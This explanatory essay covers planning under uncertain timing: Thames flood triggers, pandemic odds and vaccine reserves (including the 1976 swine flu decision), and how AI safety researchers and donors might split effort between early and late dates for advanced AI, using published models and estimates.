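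The Dutch have tried to make postponement harder. Their current Delta Programme, which deals with flooding and fresh water, has its own commissioner and a dedicated fund, and reviews its main strategies every six years. Ministers can still delay, but they have to do so at a known time and with money already set aside. The British plan has regular reviews but no comparable fund.

There is very little evidence about how well adaptive plans work. Losses from major floods that exceed the defences' design are becoming more frequent in Britain and Ireland, according to *Climate change impacts on coastal flooding*, but better defences, forecasts and emergency services have largely contained the growth in risk. Most of those defences were not part of an adaptive plan, so this is evidence for flood defence in general.

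On the Thames, the first ten years tested the monitoring and the revision of dates. In 2021, 97.5% of the fixed defences were in the required condition, down from 98.6% at the five-year review and slightly below the 98% target. London has not yet reached any threshold that would require it to change from one major scheme to another. If the officials are right about the barrier, ministers will face that choice within a few years and must make it long before the water there reaches 6.5 metres.

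## How do governments prepare for a pandemic nobody can date?

London can use tide gauges to measure how close the river is to a limit, but health ministries have no similar measure for the next severe pandemic. It could begin in any year with an infection that nobody notices. Forecasters therefore tend to give the chance of a pandemic in a single year instead of a date. Small differences in that chance become differences of decades when converted into dates.

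### From yearly odds to dates

If the chance of a pandemic is *p* every year, the chance of at least one within *T* years is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵀ

| Yearly chance | 10% chance within | 50% chance within | 90% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 years | 69 years | 229 years |
| 2% | 5 years | 34 years | 114 years |
| 3% | 3 years | 23 years | 76 years |

If one forecaster puts the annual chance of a pandemic at 1% and another puts it at 3%, their median dates for the next one are 46 years apart. Yet they may agree completely about how pandemics begin, and both think next year will very probably pass without one. Even someone who knew that the annual risk was exactly 1% would have an 80% interval for the next pandemic running from year 10 to year 229, and no further research on the odds could narrow it.

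If the annual risk is constant, a pandemic also never becomes overdue. At 1% a year, the median wait is still 69 years after three decades without one. Those quiet decades are only weak evidence about the size of the risk. Thirty quiet years are only about 1.8 times as probable at 1% as at 3%, so the two forecasters could reasonably keep disagreeing for most of their careers.

For a planner, the yearly odds are more useful than the median date, because

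expected yearly benefit of being ready = *p* × harm that readiness would prevent

Suppose readiness would prevent $1 trillion of harm in a pandemic. If it costs $5 billion a year, it is worth having at any annual risk above 0.5%, so both forecasters would pay for it. If it costs $20 billion a year, the threshold is 2% and they disagree about whether to pay.

### How likely is another COVID-19?

Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021) published the best-known historical estimate in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*. They collected records of 476 epidemics since 1600 and measured each one's intensity as deaths per year for every thousand people in the world. The mix of mild and severe epidemics had followed the same pattern for centuries, but the number of epidemics per year had varied ninefold, so they took the pattern of severity from the long record and the frequency from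 2000 to 2019. They concluded that an epidemic at least as intense as COVID-19 should come every 59 years on average, and one as intense as the influenza of 1918 every 400 years.

The journal published *Correction for Marani et al., Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (2023) in March 2023. Glennerster, Snyder and Tan (2023), in *Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics*, used the corrected work and got an average of 105 years for COVID-19 instead of 59. Their calculation is roughly

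7 epidemics in 20 years × 2.7% of epidemics at least that intense ≈ 1% a year

Counting twelve recent epidemics instead of seven would have given an average of about 61 years. The original 95% interval, 55 to 64 years, allowed only for errors in the old death tolls, and the later estimate is far outside it.

The answer also depends on how many people COVID-19 killed. Marani and colleagues used a recorded toll of about 2.5 million a year. Glennerster and colleagues also cite a higher estimate of 21.3 million over three years. With that toll, the same formula makes COVID-19 a one-in-215-year event.

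Simulations give higher odds. In *Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential*, Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues (2023) combine epidemiology with models of extreme events, and put the yearly chance of an event that kills as many people as COVID-19 at 2 to 3%. They expect respiratory pandemics to kill 2.5 million people a year on average, with most of the deaths in a few years, and think this is probably an underestimate because they modelled only some pathogens. Metabiota, an epidemic-risk modelling firm, has taken a similar approach, according to the Center for Global Development, a think tank. Outsiders can't fully check the 2023 results because Madhav and colleagues treat some of their data and code as commercial secrets.

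| Estimate | Event | Yearly chance | Median wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marani and colleagues, before the correction | As intense as COVID-19 | 1.7% | 41 years |
| Glennerster and colleagues | As intense as COVID-19 | About 1% | 72 years |
| Madhav and colleagues | As deadly as COVID-19 | 2–3% | 23–34 years |
| Marani and colleagues, before the correction | As intense as the 1918 influenza | 0.25% | 277 years |

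Marani and colleagues warn that environmental change could triple the rate at which new diseases emerge, which would shorten the average interval between pandemics like that of 1918 from 400 years to 127.

### Too little warning to build a factory

A flood trigger works because the sea takes decades to rise from the trigger level to the limit. An outbreak can grow much faster than anyone can build. If infections double every week, 100 cases become about 100 million in 20 weeks.

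Vaccine makers normally wait for proof that a vaccine works before they build commercial-scale production lines. This delays mass vaccination until at least six months after approval, according to *Market design to accelerate COVID-19 vaccine supply* (Castillo, Ahuja and colleagues, 2021). For COVID-19, producing enough vaccine for 70% of the world's people took about two years after the virus was detected. Most of that time went on expanding production, not on discovering or approving vaccines.

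A first cluster of cases can still usefully trigger quick steps, such as switching an existing production line to the new virus or opening vaccination clinics. But the factories, trained staff and supplies of glass vials have to be there already. The staged plan in the invented example was attractive partly because the government could do the slow or cheap parts early, whereas building the capacity to make and deliver vaccines is both slow and expensive.

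### The swine flu decision of 1976

In January 1976, a new influenza virus spread among recruits at Fort Dix, an American army base. One soldier died, 13 others fell ill, and up to 500 more seem to have caught the virus without falling ill. It was related to the virus that scientists blamed for the 1918 pandemic, and few people under 50 had any protection. But by March, nobody had found it spreading between people anywhere else. *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978) uses official files and interviews to reconstruct the government's response.

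Its vaccine advisers met on 10 March. Most of them privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2% and 20%, but they did not discuss these figures at the meeting. The virologist Edwin Kilbourne thought a pandemic very likely. He had recently argued in the *New York Times* that pandemics came every eleven years, but his evidence was three outbreaks, in 1946, 1957 and 1968, which is weak evidence of a cycle.

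The private odds may also have mixed up two questions, whether the virus would spread and whether it would be as deadly as in 1918. If the two were independent and each had a 2% chance, the chance of both was only 0.04%. At 20% each, it was 4%. Officials soon dropped these distinctions. David Sencer, the director of the Center for Disease Control, wrote to his superiors of a "strong possibility" of widespread swine flu. Two days later the health secretary, David Mathews, told the budget director that the virus was projected to kill a million Americans that year.

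Manufacturers grew the vaccine in eggs and needed a decision on supplies within about two weeks, but the government could have taken longer to decide whether to inject anyone. Sencer combined making the vaccine and giving it to all 213 million Americans in a single "go or no go" decision.

One adviser, Russell Alexander, wanted to make the vaccine and then wait for more evidence. He asked at what point, in the preparations or in the spread of the disease, they would stop and stockpile the doses instead, but nobody answered him. Sencer's staff had already rejected a stockpile, because the vaccine took two weeks to work and air travellers could spread the virus across the country in that time. Officials also feared having to explain, after people had died, why they had left the vaccine in a refrigerator. Vaccinating everybody in two to four weeks would have made waiting safer, and Vice President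 Rockefeller suggested asking the military how to do it, but nobody pursued the idea.

President Ford announced the programme in March, and Congress provided $135 million. Vaccination began on 1 October and reached more than 40 million people in two and a half months, twice as many as in any previous flu season. The pandemic never came, and on 16 December officials suspended the programme because some vaccinated people had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis that is occasionally fatal. Early data suggested that vaccination made the syndrome eleven times as likely, and that the risk was about 1 in 105,000 of developing it and 1 in 2 million of dying from it. Among 40 million people, that would mean about 380 cases and 20 deaths.

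Those deaths don't by themselves show that waiting would have been better. At the same death rate, vaccinating all 213 million Americans would have killed about 107 people. Suppose a pandemic would have killed a million people without early vaccination and none with it. If the chance of that pandemic was 4%, early vaccination would have saved 40,000 lives on average, and waiting would have been safer only if it lost less than about 0.3% of them. If the chance was 0.04%, early vaccination would have saved 400 lives on average, and waiting would have been safer if it lost less than about a quarter of them. The advisers could therefore have reached opposite conclusions from different ends of their own range, and they never compared their figures.

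The speed of vaccination also mattered. In *Reflections*, the final chapter of the report, Neustadt and Fineberg mention sceptics who thought the states could have organised and completed vaccination within two months of a second outbreak, if they had the doses. If infections doubled every week, an outbreak of 500 would have grown to about 200,000 in two months, a small fraction of the population. If they doubled every three and a half days, it would have grown to about 85 million. A stockpile was therefore a good plan only if infections grew at the slower rate.

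Neustadt and Fineberg think the government should have separated the two decisions and written down the assumptions behind each. They think officials should also have said what evidence would make them change course and what they would do instead, which is a fuller version of Alexander's question. The government could, for instance, have bought the eggs in March and agreed to start vaccinating only after a second outbreak of a given size. Sencer was proud of having refused to put numbers on his judgements, but Neustadt and Fineberg wanted experts to do it so that anyone whose numbers differed would have to explain why.

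When another strain of influenza broke out in a Miami nursing home in early 1977, a new health secretary released unused doses of a vaccine that covered both strains, but only for people at high risk.

### Building before the vaccine works

In 1976 manufacturers already knew how to make the vaccine, but in a pandemic caused by an unfamiliar virus, governments may have to pay for production lines before anyone knows which vaccine will work. About 70% of vaccine programmes fail in clinical trials, so much of this money is spent on vaccines that nobody will use.

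Castillo and colleagues estimated the value of faster vaccine production during COVID-19. They assumed that the pandemic did $1 trillion of harm a month, doubling the International Monetary Fund's estimate of lost output to allow for damage to health and education. The table shows the benefit of different amounts of production capacity over two years, if half became available in January 2021 and half in April.

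| Capacity (courses a year) | Benefit | Time to vaccinate 70% of the world |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | $10.5 trillion | 66 months |
| 2 billion | $15.0 trillion | 34 months |
| 3 billion | $17.4 trillion | 23 months |
| 4 billion | $18.8 trillion | 18 months |
| 5 billion | $19.7 trillion | 14 months |

With 3 billion courses a year, the average benefit is about $5,800 per course, while governments were paying manufacturers $6 to $40. A manufacturer therefore receives a tiny share of the benefit of working faster. If a government orders a fixed number of doses, the firm can save money by building a small factory and delivering slowly. Castillo and colleagues recommend that governments pay for capacity instead. Ahuja, Athey and colleagues add in *Preparing for a Pandemic* (2021) that buyers should bear most of the risk of failure but leave manufacturers some incentive to succeed.

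Glennerster and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the next pandemic. They propose that the world spend $60 billion at the start and about $5 billion a year afterwards on enough extra capacity to make 24 billion vaccine courses a year. That is several times the world's population, because most of the production lines would be set up for vaccines that fail. They assume that 30% of the capacity could make a successful vaccine at once, another 40% could switch to one after two to six months, and the rest would be useless during the pandemic.

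The aim is to vaccinate 70% of the world within six months, about seven months sooner than if governments waited for the pandemic and then built vaccine production lines as fast as they could. Compared with waiting, the programme adds $35 billion to expected costs, after income from renting out idle lines, and $539 billion to expected benefits. The net gain is $504 billion in present value.

| Assumption | Net gain over waiting |
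|---|---|
| Main estimate | $504 billion |
| Pandemics are half as likely | $293 billion |
| Pandemics are twice as likely | $749 billion |
| Vaccines prevent 30% of the remaining harm, not 50% | $288 billion |
| Discount rate of 6%, not 4% | $328 billion |
| Discount rate of 2% | $1,045 billion |

Doubling the risk slightly less than doubles the gain, because the calculation stops at the next pandemic and a higher risk mainly brings that pandemic forward. The programme would be worse than waiting only if pandemics were about twenty times rarer than the main estimate, which would make another COVID-19 roughly a one-in-2,000-year event. All the published estimates of the risk are well above that, so a government can accept or reject the programme without deciding which estimate is right.

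Governments may still wait for one another to pay. A country that builds capacity early competes less for scarce supplies when the pandemic begins, so its neighbours benefit without paying. But large countries have good reason to act alone. Glennerster and colleagues estimate that an American programme would benefit the United States by $61 billion, or $183 per person.

The member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025, but it deals more with sharing vaccines than with building the capacity to make them. Participating manufacturers would aim to supply the WHO with 20% of their output during a pandemic, at least half of it free. At the time of adoption, countries still had to negotiate the annex needed to implement this, and the United States had left the talks. During COVID-19, production of mRNA vaccines peaked at 580 million doses a month.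 A fifth of that would cover 58 million people a month at two doses each. Poorer countries would therefore need higher total production as well as a guaranteed share.

### Readiness in the quiet years

A reserve has to last until the pandemic comes. Glennerster and colleagues assume that vaccine capacity wears out at 8% a year, which accounts for the $5 billion of annual spending. If governments built the factories and then stopped maintaining them, half the capacity would be gone in about eight years. Only 15% would remain after 23 years, the median wait if the yearly risk is 3%, and almost none would remain after 69 years, the median wait if the yearly risk is 1%.

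Stored goods expire too. If masks and medicines last five years, a government should expect to buy the whole stock about 20 times before a pandemic at a yearly risk of 1%, or about seven times at 3%. Stored vaccines may also not match the virus that arrives.

Other faults appear only when somebody tries to use the reserve. The American firm Emergent BioSolutions had a contract to keep capacity ready, but contamination prevented it from supplying Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccine as planned. Glennerster and colleagues suggest letting reserve lines make other vaccines between pandemics, which would keep staff in practice and give inspectors a working factory to check.

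Commercial demand will not keep enough vaccine production lines open. Manufacturers reportedly began to close some mRNA lines when people stopped buying COVID-19 vaccines. Even at the peak rate of 580 million doses a month, making two doses of mRNA vaccine for 70% of the world would take more than a year and a half.

Political interest can fade quickly. By March 1977, a year after President Ford announced a national swine flu vaccination programme, the federal government had gone back to leaving influenza vaccine to private manufacturers. But total spending doesn't always fall after a scare. 80,000 Hours' *Preventing catastrophic pandemics* puts American spending on biodefence at $17 billion in 2019 and $27 billion in 2026. Governments can still cut funding for particular vaccines while total spending rises.

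In January 2025 the US health department awarded Moderna about $590 million for an mRNA vaccine against influenza viruses including H5N1, a bird flu that sometimes infects people. It cancelled the award in May, and in August it began to wind down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., argued that these vaccines protect poorly against respiratory infections and that the money should go to other types of vaccine.

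Glennerster and colleagues assume a 50% chance that both mRNA and other vaccines work against a new virus, a 15% chance that only mRNA works, and a 15% chance that only the others work. These assumptions give a rough idea of what a country would lose by giving up mRNA altogether. Its chance of having a working vaccine would fall from 80% to 65%. It would also wait longer, since they expect an mRNA line to switch to a new vaccine in two months and other lines to take six. The American cuts ended development projects but did not close every mRNA factory, so the actual loss is probably smaller. Relying on mRNA alone would also be unwise, because it too would reduce the chance of a working vaccine to 65%.

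Cancellations can make later contracts more expensive. Suppose a firm needs 20 yearly payments to cover the cost of a reserve factory, and sees a 10% chance each year that the government will cancel. On average it will receive fewer than nine payments, so it has to charge more than twice as much per year.

### The case for spending less

A finance minister could accept the estimates and still hesitate. At a yearly risk of 1%, there is a 90% chance that ten years will pass without another COVID-19. By then the global programme would have cost about $110 billion before rental income and produced little benefit, while people died of diseases that the money could have treated. Glennerster and colleagues find that the gain falls only to $494 billion if each dollar of public money costs society $1.30, but this test does not compare the programme with the best alternative use of the money. On their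 main figures, the programme returns about $15 for each extra dollar of cost, so a minister who knows of a health programme with a higher return should fund that one first.

The $15 figure would be uncertain even if the odds of a pandemic were known. Deaths make up 73% of the expected losses, and the total depends heavily on disasters worse than any in the record. Glennerster and colleagues cap the severity of a pandemic at the highest credible estimate for 1918, which gives an expected global cost of $712 billion a year. The expected cost is $1,486 billion without the cap and $494 billion with a cap half as high.

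Glennerster, Snyder and Tan took many of their figures for vaccine costs and production from Castillo and colleagues, who relied on news reports and interviews with industry experts. All three also belonged to that group, so the two studies are not independent evidence for building capacity early. *Investing in Vaccines to Mitigate Harm from COVID-19 and Future Pandemics*, by Glennerster, Che and colleagues, also finds that manufacturers have too little incentive to work quickly, but Snyder is again a co-author.

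The extra vaccine capacity would also prevent only about 6% of the expected loss from the next major pandemic, which is $8.4 trillion in present value. Governments might do more good by spending some of the remaining money on antiviral drugs, protective equipment or detecting outbreaks. Drugs and equipment are simpler to make than vaccines and easier to produce quickly in an emergency, so they need less standing capacity.

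A government with these doubts could start with a smaller reserve. Half the capacity would cost $30 billion upfront and provide a net gain of $303 billion, about 60% of the gain from the full programme. A second $30 billion would add $201 billion to the net gain, and a further $53 billion would add another $201 billion.

Governments can also vaccinate more people with what existing factories produce. Castillo and colleagues suggest smaller doses, a longer gap before the second dose, and a single dose for people who have already had the disease. If half a dose protected people nearly as well as a full one, each factory could supply almost twice as many people. Governments would have to test this for each new vaccine, but they could design the trials and agree on the rules beforehand for much less than the price of a second factory.

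## How should effort be divided between early and late dates?

People who want advanced AI to go well have to decide how much effort to aim at each possible date, because much of the preparation suits only some dates. A reserve vaccine factory, by contrast, is useful whether the next pandemic comes in three years or in sixty, as long as somebody maintains it. William MacAskill and Mia Taylor give examples for AI in Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026). Detailed plans for reducing risk with existing techniques are most valuable if AI companies fully automate their research by the end of 2027. Outreach to students, or support for a politician running for a junior office, is worth much more if that happens in 2035 or 2045.

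### Dividing a hundred researchers

The aim is to choose the amounts of effort *x*(*t*) that maximise

Σ *p*(*t*) × *m*(*t*) × *f*(*x*(*t*))

Here *p*(*t*) is the probability that the event comes at date *t*, and *m*(*t*) is *leverage*, how much a unit of effort achieves if the event comes then. The function *f* describes how results grow with effort, and the total effort *X* is fixed.

If results grew in a straight line, everybody should work on the date with the highest *p* × *m*. But the first ten researchers on a problem usually make the easy improvements, and the next ten achieve less. A common assumption is that *f* is a logarithm, so that each doubling of effort adds the same amount. One more researcher aimed at date *t* then adds about *p*(*t*)*m*(*t*)/*x*(*t*). In the best division this figure is the same for every date, since otherwise moving somebody would help. So

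*x*(*t*) / *X* = *p*(*t*)*m*(*t*) / Σ *p*(*s*)*m*(*s*)

and each date's share of the effort is proportional to its probability times its leverage.

Suppose 100 researchers are preparing for the invented event, which has a 40% chance of coming early. If leverage is equal for both dates, 40 should work on the early date. If leverage is three times as high for the early date, probability times leverage is 1.2 for the early date and 0.6 for the late one, so 67 should work on the early date. The answer also depends on how quickly returns diminish. If results grew with the square root of effort, the shares would be proportional to the squares of those products, and 80 researchers should work on the early date.

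A newcomer's best choice depends on how other researchers divide their effort. If 80 researchers already work on the early date and 20 on the late one, and returns are logarithmic, the next researcher adds 1.2/80 = 0.015 by joining the larger group and 0.6/20 = 0.03 by joining the smaller one. The late date is then the better choice, despite its lower leverage. In *What timelines to act on*, Delaney suggests measuring how AI safety workers currently divide their effort, which would supply the actual size of each group.

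The logarithm already accounts for how many people are working on each date, so the multiplier should not. A planner who triples the weight on early dates because few people work on them, and then applies the formula, counts that shortage twice.

The community should divide its effort between early and late dates, but each member should usually focus on one. One person's work is too little to noticeably reduce the value of further work on the same date, and people are better at some kinds of work than others. Suppose an employee of an AI company can do 3 units of useful work a year for an early date or 1 for a late one, and a student can do 1 for an early date or 2 for a late one. If both split their time equally, they produce 2 units for the early date and 1.5 for the late one. If each specialises, they produce 3 and 2. Delaney similarly advises people at the leading AI developers and in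 key government jobs to focus on very short timelines, and high-school students to focus on longer ones, even if they all agree on the probabilities.

### Two early models

Toby Ord wrote *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) for the Global Priorities Project, shortly after a survey of 174 experts gave a median date of 2040 for roughly human-level AI. With about 25 years to go, he thought that specific safety research would suffer from *nearsightedness*, meaning that researchers could easily choose the wrong risk or work hard on a problem that later tools would make simple. He found it plausible that such research was worth less than a tenth of the same work done later, and that recruiting people or correcting the field's direction could be worth ten times as much. His main exception was research with many stages that have to be done in order, which may need an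 early start.

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, added uncertainty about the date. Many people would get the chance to work on a risk that came late, but only those already working could do anything about one that came early. He compared a little extra work for AI arriving within 20 years (*S*, for soon) with a little extra work for AI arriving 20 to 70 years away (*L*, for later):

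value of soon work / value of later work = *p*(*S*)/*p*(*L*) × *n*(*S*)/*n*(*L*) × *r*(*L*)/*r*(*S*)

The term *n* is how relevant today's work will be, which allows for nearsightedness, and *r* is the total work that people will do on the problem before they need a solution. Dividing by *r* comes from the logarithm, which Cotton-Barratt uses because nobody knows how hard the problem is, even to within a factor of ten or a hundred. With that much uncertainty, going from 10 researchers to 20 is about as likely to solve the problem as going from 1,000 to 2,000.

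The median estimates from researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute give 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 ≈ 3.3. By these medians, work on early AI was about three times as valuable as work on late AI, although early AI was only about a fifth as likely. The individual estimates varied so much that combining the lowest answer to each question gives a ratio of 0.12, and combining the highest gives 153.

That model assumes that work done today doesn't affect how much work people do later. Cotton-Barratt also tried the opposite assumption, that existing work attracts more, so that the total grows exponentially. Increasing the total by 1% today then makes it 1% higher at every later date, so the comparison depends on how much work people have already done on each problem. With this assumption, the medians give 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, which makes work on late AI about one and a half times as valuable as work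 on early AI. He expected the truth to lie between the two models. Much of the present argument is still about whether a given kind of work attracts more work, as recruitment does, or only helps directly.

### Is a master's degree worth two years?

The blog post *Timelines to what?* (tlevin, 2026) applies this kind of reasoning to the choice between starting a policy job in January 2027 and first taking a two-year master's degree. The degree would make the person 40% more effective until the end of 2036 and have no effect after that.

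Suppose they plan around a median date of the end of 2033 for transformative AI. Starting work now gives them seven years before that date. Taking the degree first leaves five years at 1.4 times the effect, which is equivalent to seven years without the degree, so the options tie.

In general, if *a* is the weight on work done in 2027–28 and *b* is the weight on work done from 2029 to 2036, the degree is better when 1.4*b* is more than *a* + *b*, which means *b* is more than 2.5 times *a*. With the median date, *b* is exactly 2.5 times *a*.

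Replacing the median with a distribution makes the degree slightly better than starting work now. Suppose the average chance that transformative AI has not yet arrived is 90% during 2027–28, 70% during 2029–32 and 45% during 2033–36. The expected working time before it arrives is then 1.8 years in the first period and 4.6 years in the other two together. Starting work now is worth 6.4 (1.8 + 4.6), and the degree is worth 6.44.

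But some useful work remains after transformative AI arrives. People will make some of the most important decisions shortly before it arrives and others afterwards, when they decide how to use it. So tlevin weights each period by the importance of its decisions, using weights that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt endorsed in conversation: 15% before 2029, 25% in 2029–32, 20% in 2033–36 and 40% later. With these weights, the degree wins more clearly than before, by 63 to 60.

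The last step is leverage. The post multiplies the weight on the years before 2029 by 3 and the weight on the years after 2036 by one third, and leaves the rest unchanged:

15 × 3 = 45, 25 × 1 = 25, 20 × 1 = 20, 40 × ⅓ ≈ 13

These add up to about 103, so their shares are about 44%, 24%, 19% and 13%. The degree is now a much worse choice, because the student would spend the two most valuable years in class.

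| Method | Weight on 2027–28 | Weight on 2029–36 | Start work now | Take the degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median date | 2 | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Distribution (illustrative) | 1.8 | 4.6 | 6.4 | 6.44 |
| Importance of decisions | 15 | 45 | 60 | 63 |
| Importance × leverage | 45 | 45 | 90 | 63 |

The multipliers are guesses based on the median answers to a slightly different question in a 2024 internal survey, and tlevin warns that they may be totally wrong. The next table shows the results with other multipliers.

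| Multipliers before 2029, in 2029–36 and after 2036 | Share before 2029 | Share in 2029–32 | Share in 2033–36 | Share after 2036 | Degree compared with starting work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ½, 1, 2 | 6% | 19% | 15% | 60% | 20% better |
| 1, 1, 1 | 15% | 25% | 20% | 40% | 5% better |
| 2, 1, ½ | 32% | 26% | 21% | 21% | 16% worse |
| 3, 1, ⅓ | 44% | 24% | 19% | 13% | 30% worse |
| 5, 1, ⅕ | 59% | 20% | 16% | 6% | 48% worse |

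The degree is the worse choice whenever the early multiplier is above 1.2, so the conclusion holds for multipliers far below 3. Even without leverage, the degree would be the worse choice if the share of important decisions before 2029 were above about 17.5% instead of 15%, with the other shares reduced in proportion. A forecaster who expects AI to take over AI research in 2027 would probably put the share above that. With the original multipliers, the degree would have to double a person's effectiveness to break even.

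The choice of a degree is much more sensitive to these numbers than the division of a whole community's effort. As the multiplier rises from 2 to 5, the share for the years after 2028 falls from 68% to 41%, so even at 5 a good deal of work should still aim at later dates. A master's degree is also useful in many possible futures. Research aimed at late dates is riskier, because the researcher has to guess what AI will look like by then.

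### The case for early dates

Greenblatt agreed with much of Ord's 2026 argument for a broad distribution but maintained that most people should still focus on short timelines. He gave full automation of AI research about a 25% chance within two and a half years and 50% within five. At those odds, early dates would get a large share of the effort even if work on early and late dates had equal leverage.

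He also thinks leverage is higher for early dates. *Timelines to what?* sums up his reasons as neglectedness and tractability. If AI comes late, world leaders and many others will have had time to start working on the problem. If it comes soon, people can target their work better because they already know the likely companies, techniques and politicians. Greenblatt adds that early arrival is more dangerous, so he thinks most safety work can achieve more in that case.

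That last point depends on how bad the odds are. Suppose that as effort increases, the chance of a good outcome follows a logistic curve, an S-shape that is steepest in the middle and flatter at both ends. A little extra effort then raises that chance in proportion to *s*(1 − *s*), where *s* is the current chance. If *s* is 50% for an early date and 95% for a late one, extra effort raises the chance about five times as much for the early date (0.25 against 0.0475). If *s* is 1% for the early date and 40% for the late one, it raises the chance about 24 times as much for the late date (0.24 against 0.0099). Two people can therefore agree that early arrival is more dangerous but disagree about which date deserves more effort. Delaney lists both arguments and says that the one for early dates applies if catastrophe is fairly unlikely, and the one for late dates if it is very likely.

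Greenblatt also argues that work for early dates usually remains useful if AI comes late, while work for late dates is less useful if AI comes early. Switching from early dates to late ones is also easier than the reverse, because someone who prepared for 2028 and turns out to be wrong still has time to change plans. But some plans for late dates have to start now. A movement that takes fifteen years to grow will be too small in 2040 if its founders work on something else until 2030.

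Delaney tentatively suggests acting as if AI will arrive at the 30th percentile of one's distribution, the date by which the chance of arrival reaches 30%. Delaney acknowledges that this is a simplification, because a planner should weigh the effects at every date. The rule also doesn't resolve the disagreement between forecasters. Greenblatt's 30th percentile for automated AI research is about spring 2029, while a typical LEAP panellist's 30th percentile for AGI, a more demanding milestone, is in the mid-2040s.

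### What is the future worth if AI comes late?

MacAskill and Taylor think that arguments for early dates often omit a factor. Preventing an AI takeover is worth more if the future that people save is likely to go well. So they define

takeover impact = reduction in the chance of takeover × value of the future without a takeover

and estimate the second term in three scenarios for when companies fully automate AI research.

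| Automation by the end of | Likely leader | Value of the future, Taylor | Value of the future, MacAskill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | A current American front-runner | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| 2035 | Probably the United States, perhaps China | 0.27 | 0.068 |
| 2045 | The United States or China, about equally | 0.14 | 0.043 |

Each value is roughly the probability of a future close to the best possible one, assuming no AI takeover. It is the product of four probabilities: that fewer than 20 people don't seize nearly all the world's resources, that no other catastrophe ruins the future, that enough people with good values hold power, and that they neither settle on bad ideas nor fail to bargain with people who disagree. Taylor's figures for 2027 are 76%, 97%, 57% and 50%, which multiply to 0.21. (Her figures for 2045 multiply to nearer 0.16 than the published 0.14.)

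The estimates are highest for 2035. If AI comes by 2027, progress is likely to be very sudden, and a small group could more easily take control. If it comes in 2045, institutions will have had longer to prepare, but China is more likely to lead, which both writers think makes extreme concentration of power more likely. On Taylor's estimates, lowering the risk of takeover by about 1.3 percentage points in the 2027 scenario would do as much good as lowering it by one point in the 2035 scenario. On MacAskill's, it would take about 1.5 points. These thresholds leave out how likely each scenario is, and they would double if 2035 were twice as likely as 2027.

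MacAskill and Taylor think experienced researchers and policymakers who can start at once probably pass the test and should focus on early dates, but that donors probably don't pass it. Nobody could usefully spend tens of billions of dollars on AI safety by 2027, because it takes time to build organisations and train researchers. Money can also grow in the meantime. The resources of the effective altruism community, to which many AI safety donors belong, have grown by 10 to 25% a year, which over eight years would multiply them by between two and six. If AI progress is slower, donors may also have a period in which they can pay for large numbers of AI systems that do research as well as people and are still under human control. MacAskill and Taylor therefore advise donors to aim for dates closer to 2035.

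Some people work on improving the future in ways other than preventing takeover, for example by making AI-assisted coups harder. That work is useful only if no takeover happens, so its value is

trajectory impact = improvement in the future × chance of avoiding takeover

MacAskill and Taylor expect the second term to be higher for later dates, because more people will have worked on safety and progress will probably be slower. They are unsure how the first term changes, and tentatively recommend that people doing this work aim for about 2045. Greenblatt considers this the best argument against his own view, but he doubts that such work should get a large share of the effort or that it has more leverage at late dates.

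Neither writer has much confidence in the numbers. They call many of the inputs guesses that they can't fully explain, and say that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could have made 2027 look best. MacAskill's values are several times lower than Taylor's, but their ratios are close. This agreement is weak evidence because they discussed the question together. Any doubt that Chinese leadership would be so much worse also applies to the drop between 2035 and 2045.

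Still, the master's example can be adjusted for the factor it leaves out, the value of the future. Suppose the multiplier of 3 for the years before 2029 counts only how much risk a person can remove, and the 2035 scenario stands for the years that follow. Dividing by Taylor's ratio lowers the multiplier to 2.3, and dividing by MacAskill's lowers it to 1.9. Both are above 1.2, so the degree is still the worse choice. Including the value of the future therefore reverses the decision only if the original multiplier was also much too high.

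### Projects that take five years

In his 2026 essay for Forethought, Ord recommends hedging by giving early dates somewhat more effort than their probability alone would justify, because the world will be least prepared then. But he thinks people who work on AI risk underrate projects that take five years or more, such as founding a research field, building an organisation or rising through a government department.

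Ord's example is a book, which takes about five years to write, publish and have an effect. He puts the chance of transformative AI within that time at about one in five, so the book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. He once decided against another book because he thought time was too short, and now considers that argument weaker than it seemed. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), he concedes that a five-year project might lose as much as half its expected value. That loss would still be small compared with the gain if the project could do ten or a hundred times as much good as the alternative.

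A discount of 20% is too small if early work has more leverage, as Ord recognises. Suppose a quick project helps whenever AI arrives, but a slow one helps only if AI takes more than five years. If *p* is the chance that AI arrives sooner, and leverage is *m* times as high in that case, the slow project has to be better than the quick one by a factor of

1 + *pm* / (1 − *p*)

| Chance that AI arrives within five years | Factor needed with equal leverage | Factor needed if early leverage is triple |
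|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 | 1.75 |
| 50% | 2 | 4 |

The top row uses Ord's probability and the bottom row uses Greenblatt's, although Greenblatt's is for the automation of AI research, which could happen well before AI transforms the world. Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it is still their best about half the time after they allow for AI timelines, because people's best option is often several times better than their next. That seems reasonable if the required factor is 1.75, but if it is 4, slow projects would need to be exceptional.

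In 2009 Ord and MacAskill started Giving What We Can, which asks people to donate part of their income to effective charities, and by 2026 more than 10,000 people had joined. Ord thinks this has done thousands of times as much good as he could have done alone. But a founder can't know beforehand which new organisation will grow like that, and people hear less about the ones that failed. A planner should therefore judge such projects by their average result, not the best one.

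People may also avoid slow projects because they imagine how foolish they would feel if AI arrived a year before they finished. Ord regards this as a mistake, since a plan can fail and still have been the best choice on the information available. In 2015, Cotton-Barratt suspected that a similar fear put people off preparing for early AI, because they would probably look foolish if they spent twenty years on it and early AI never came. A planner who minimises regret would give weight to both fears, but someone trying to do the most good on average should ignore them.

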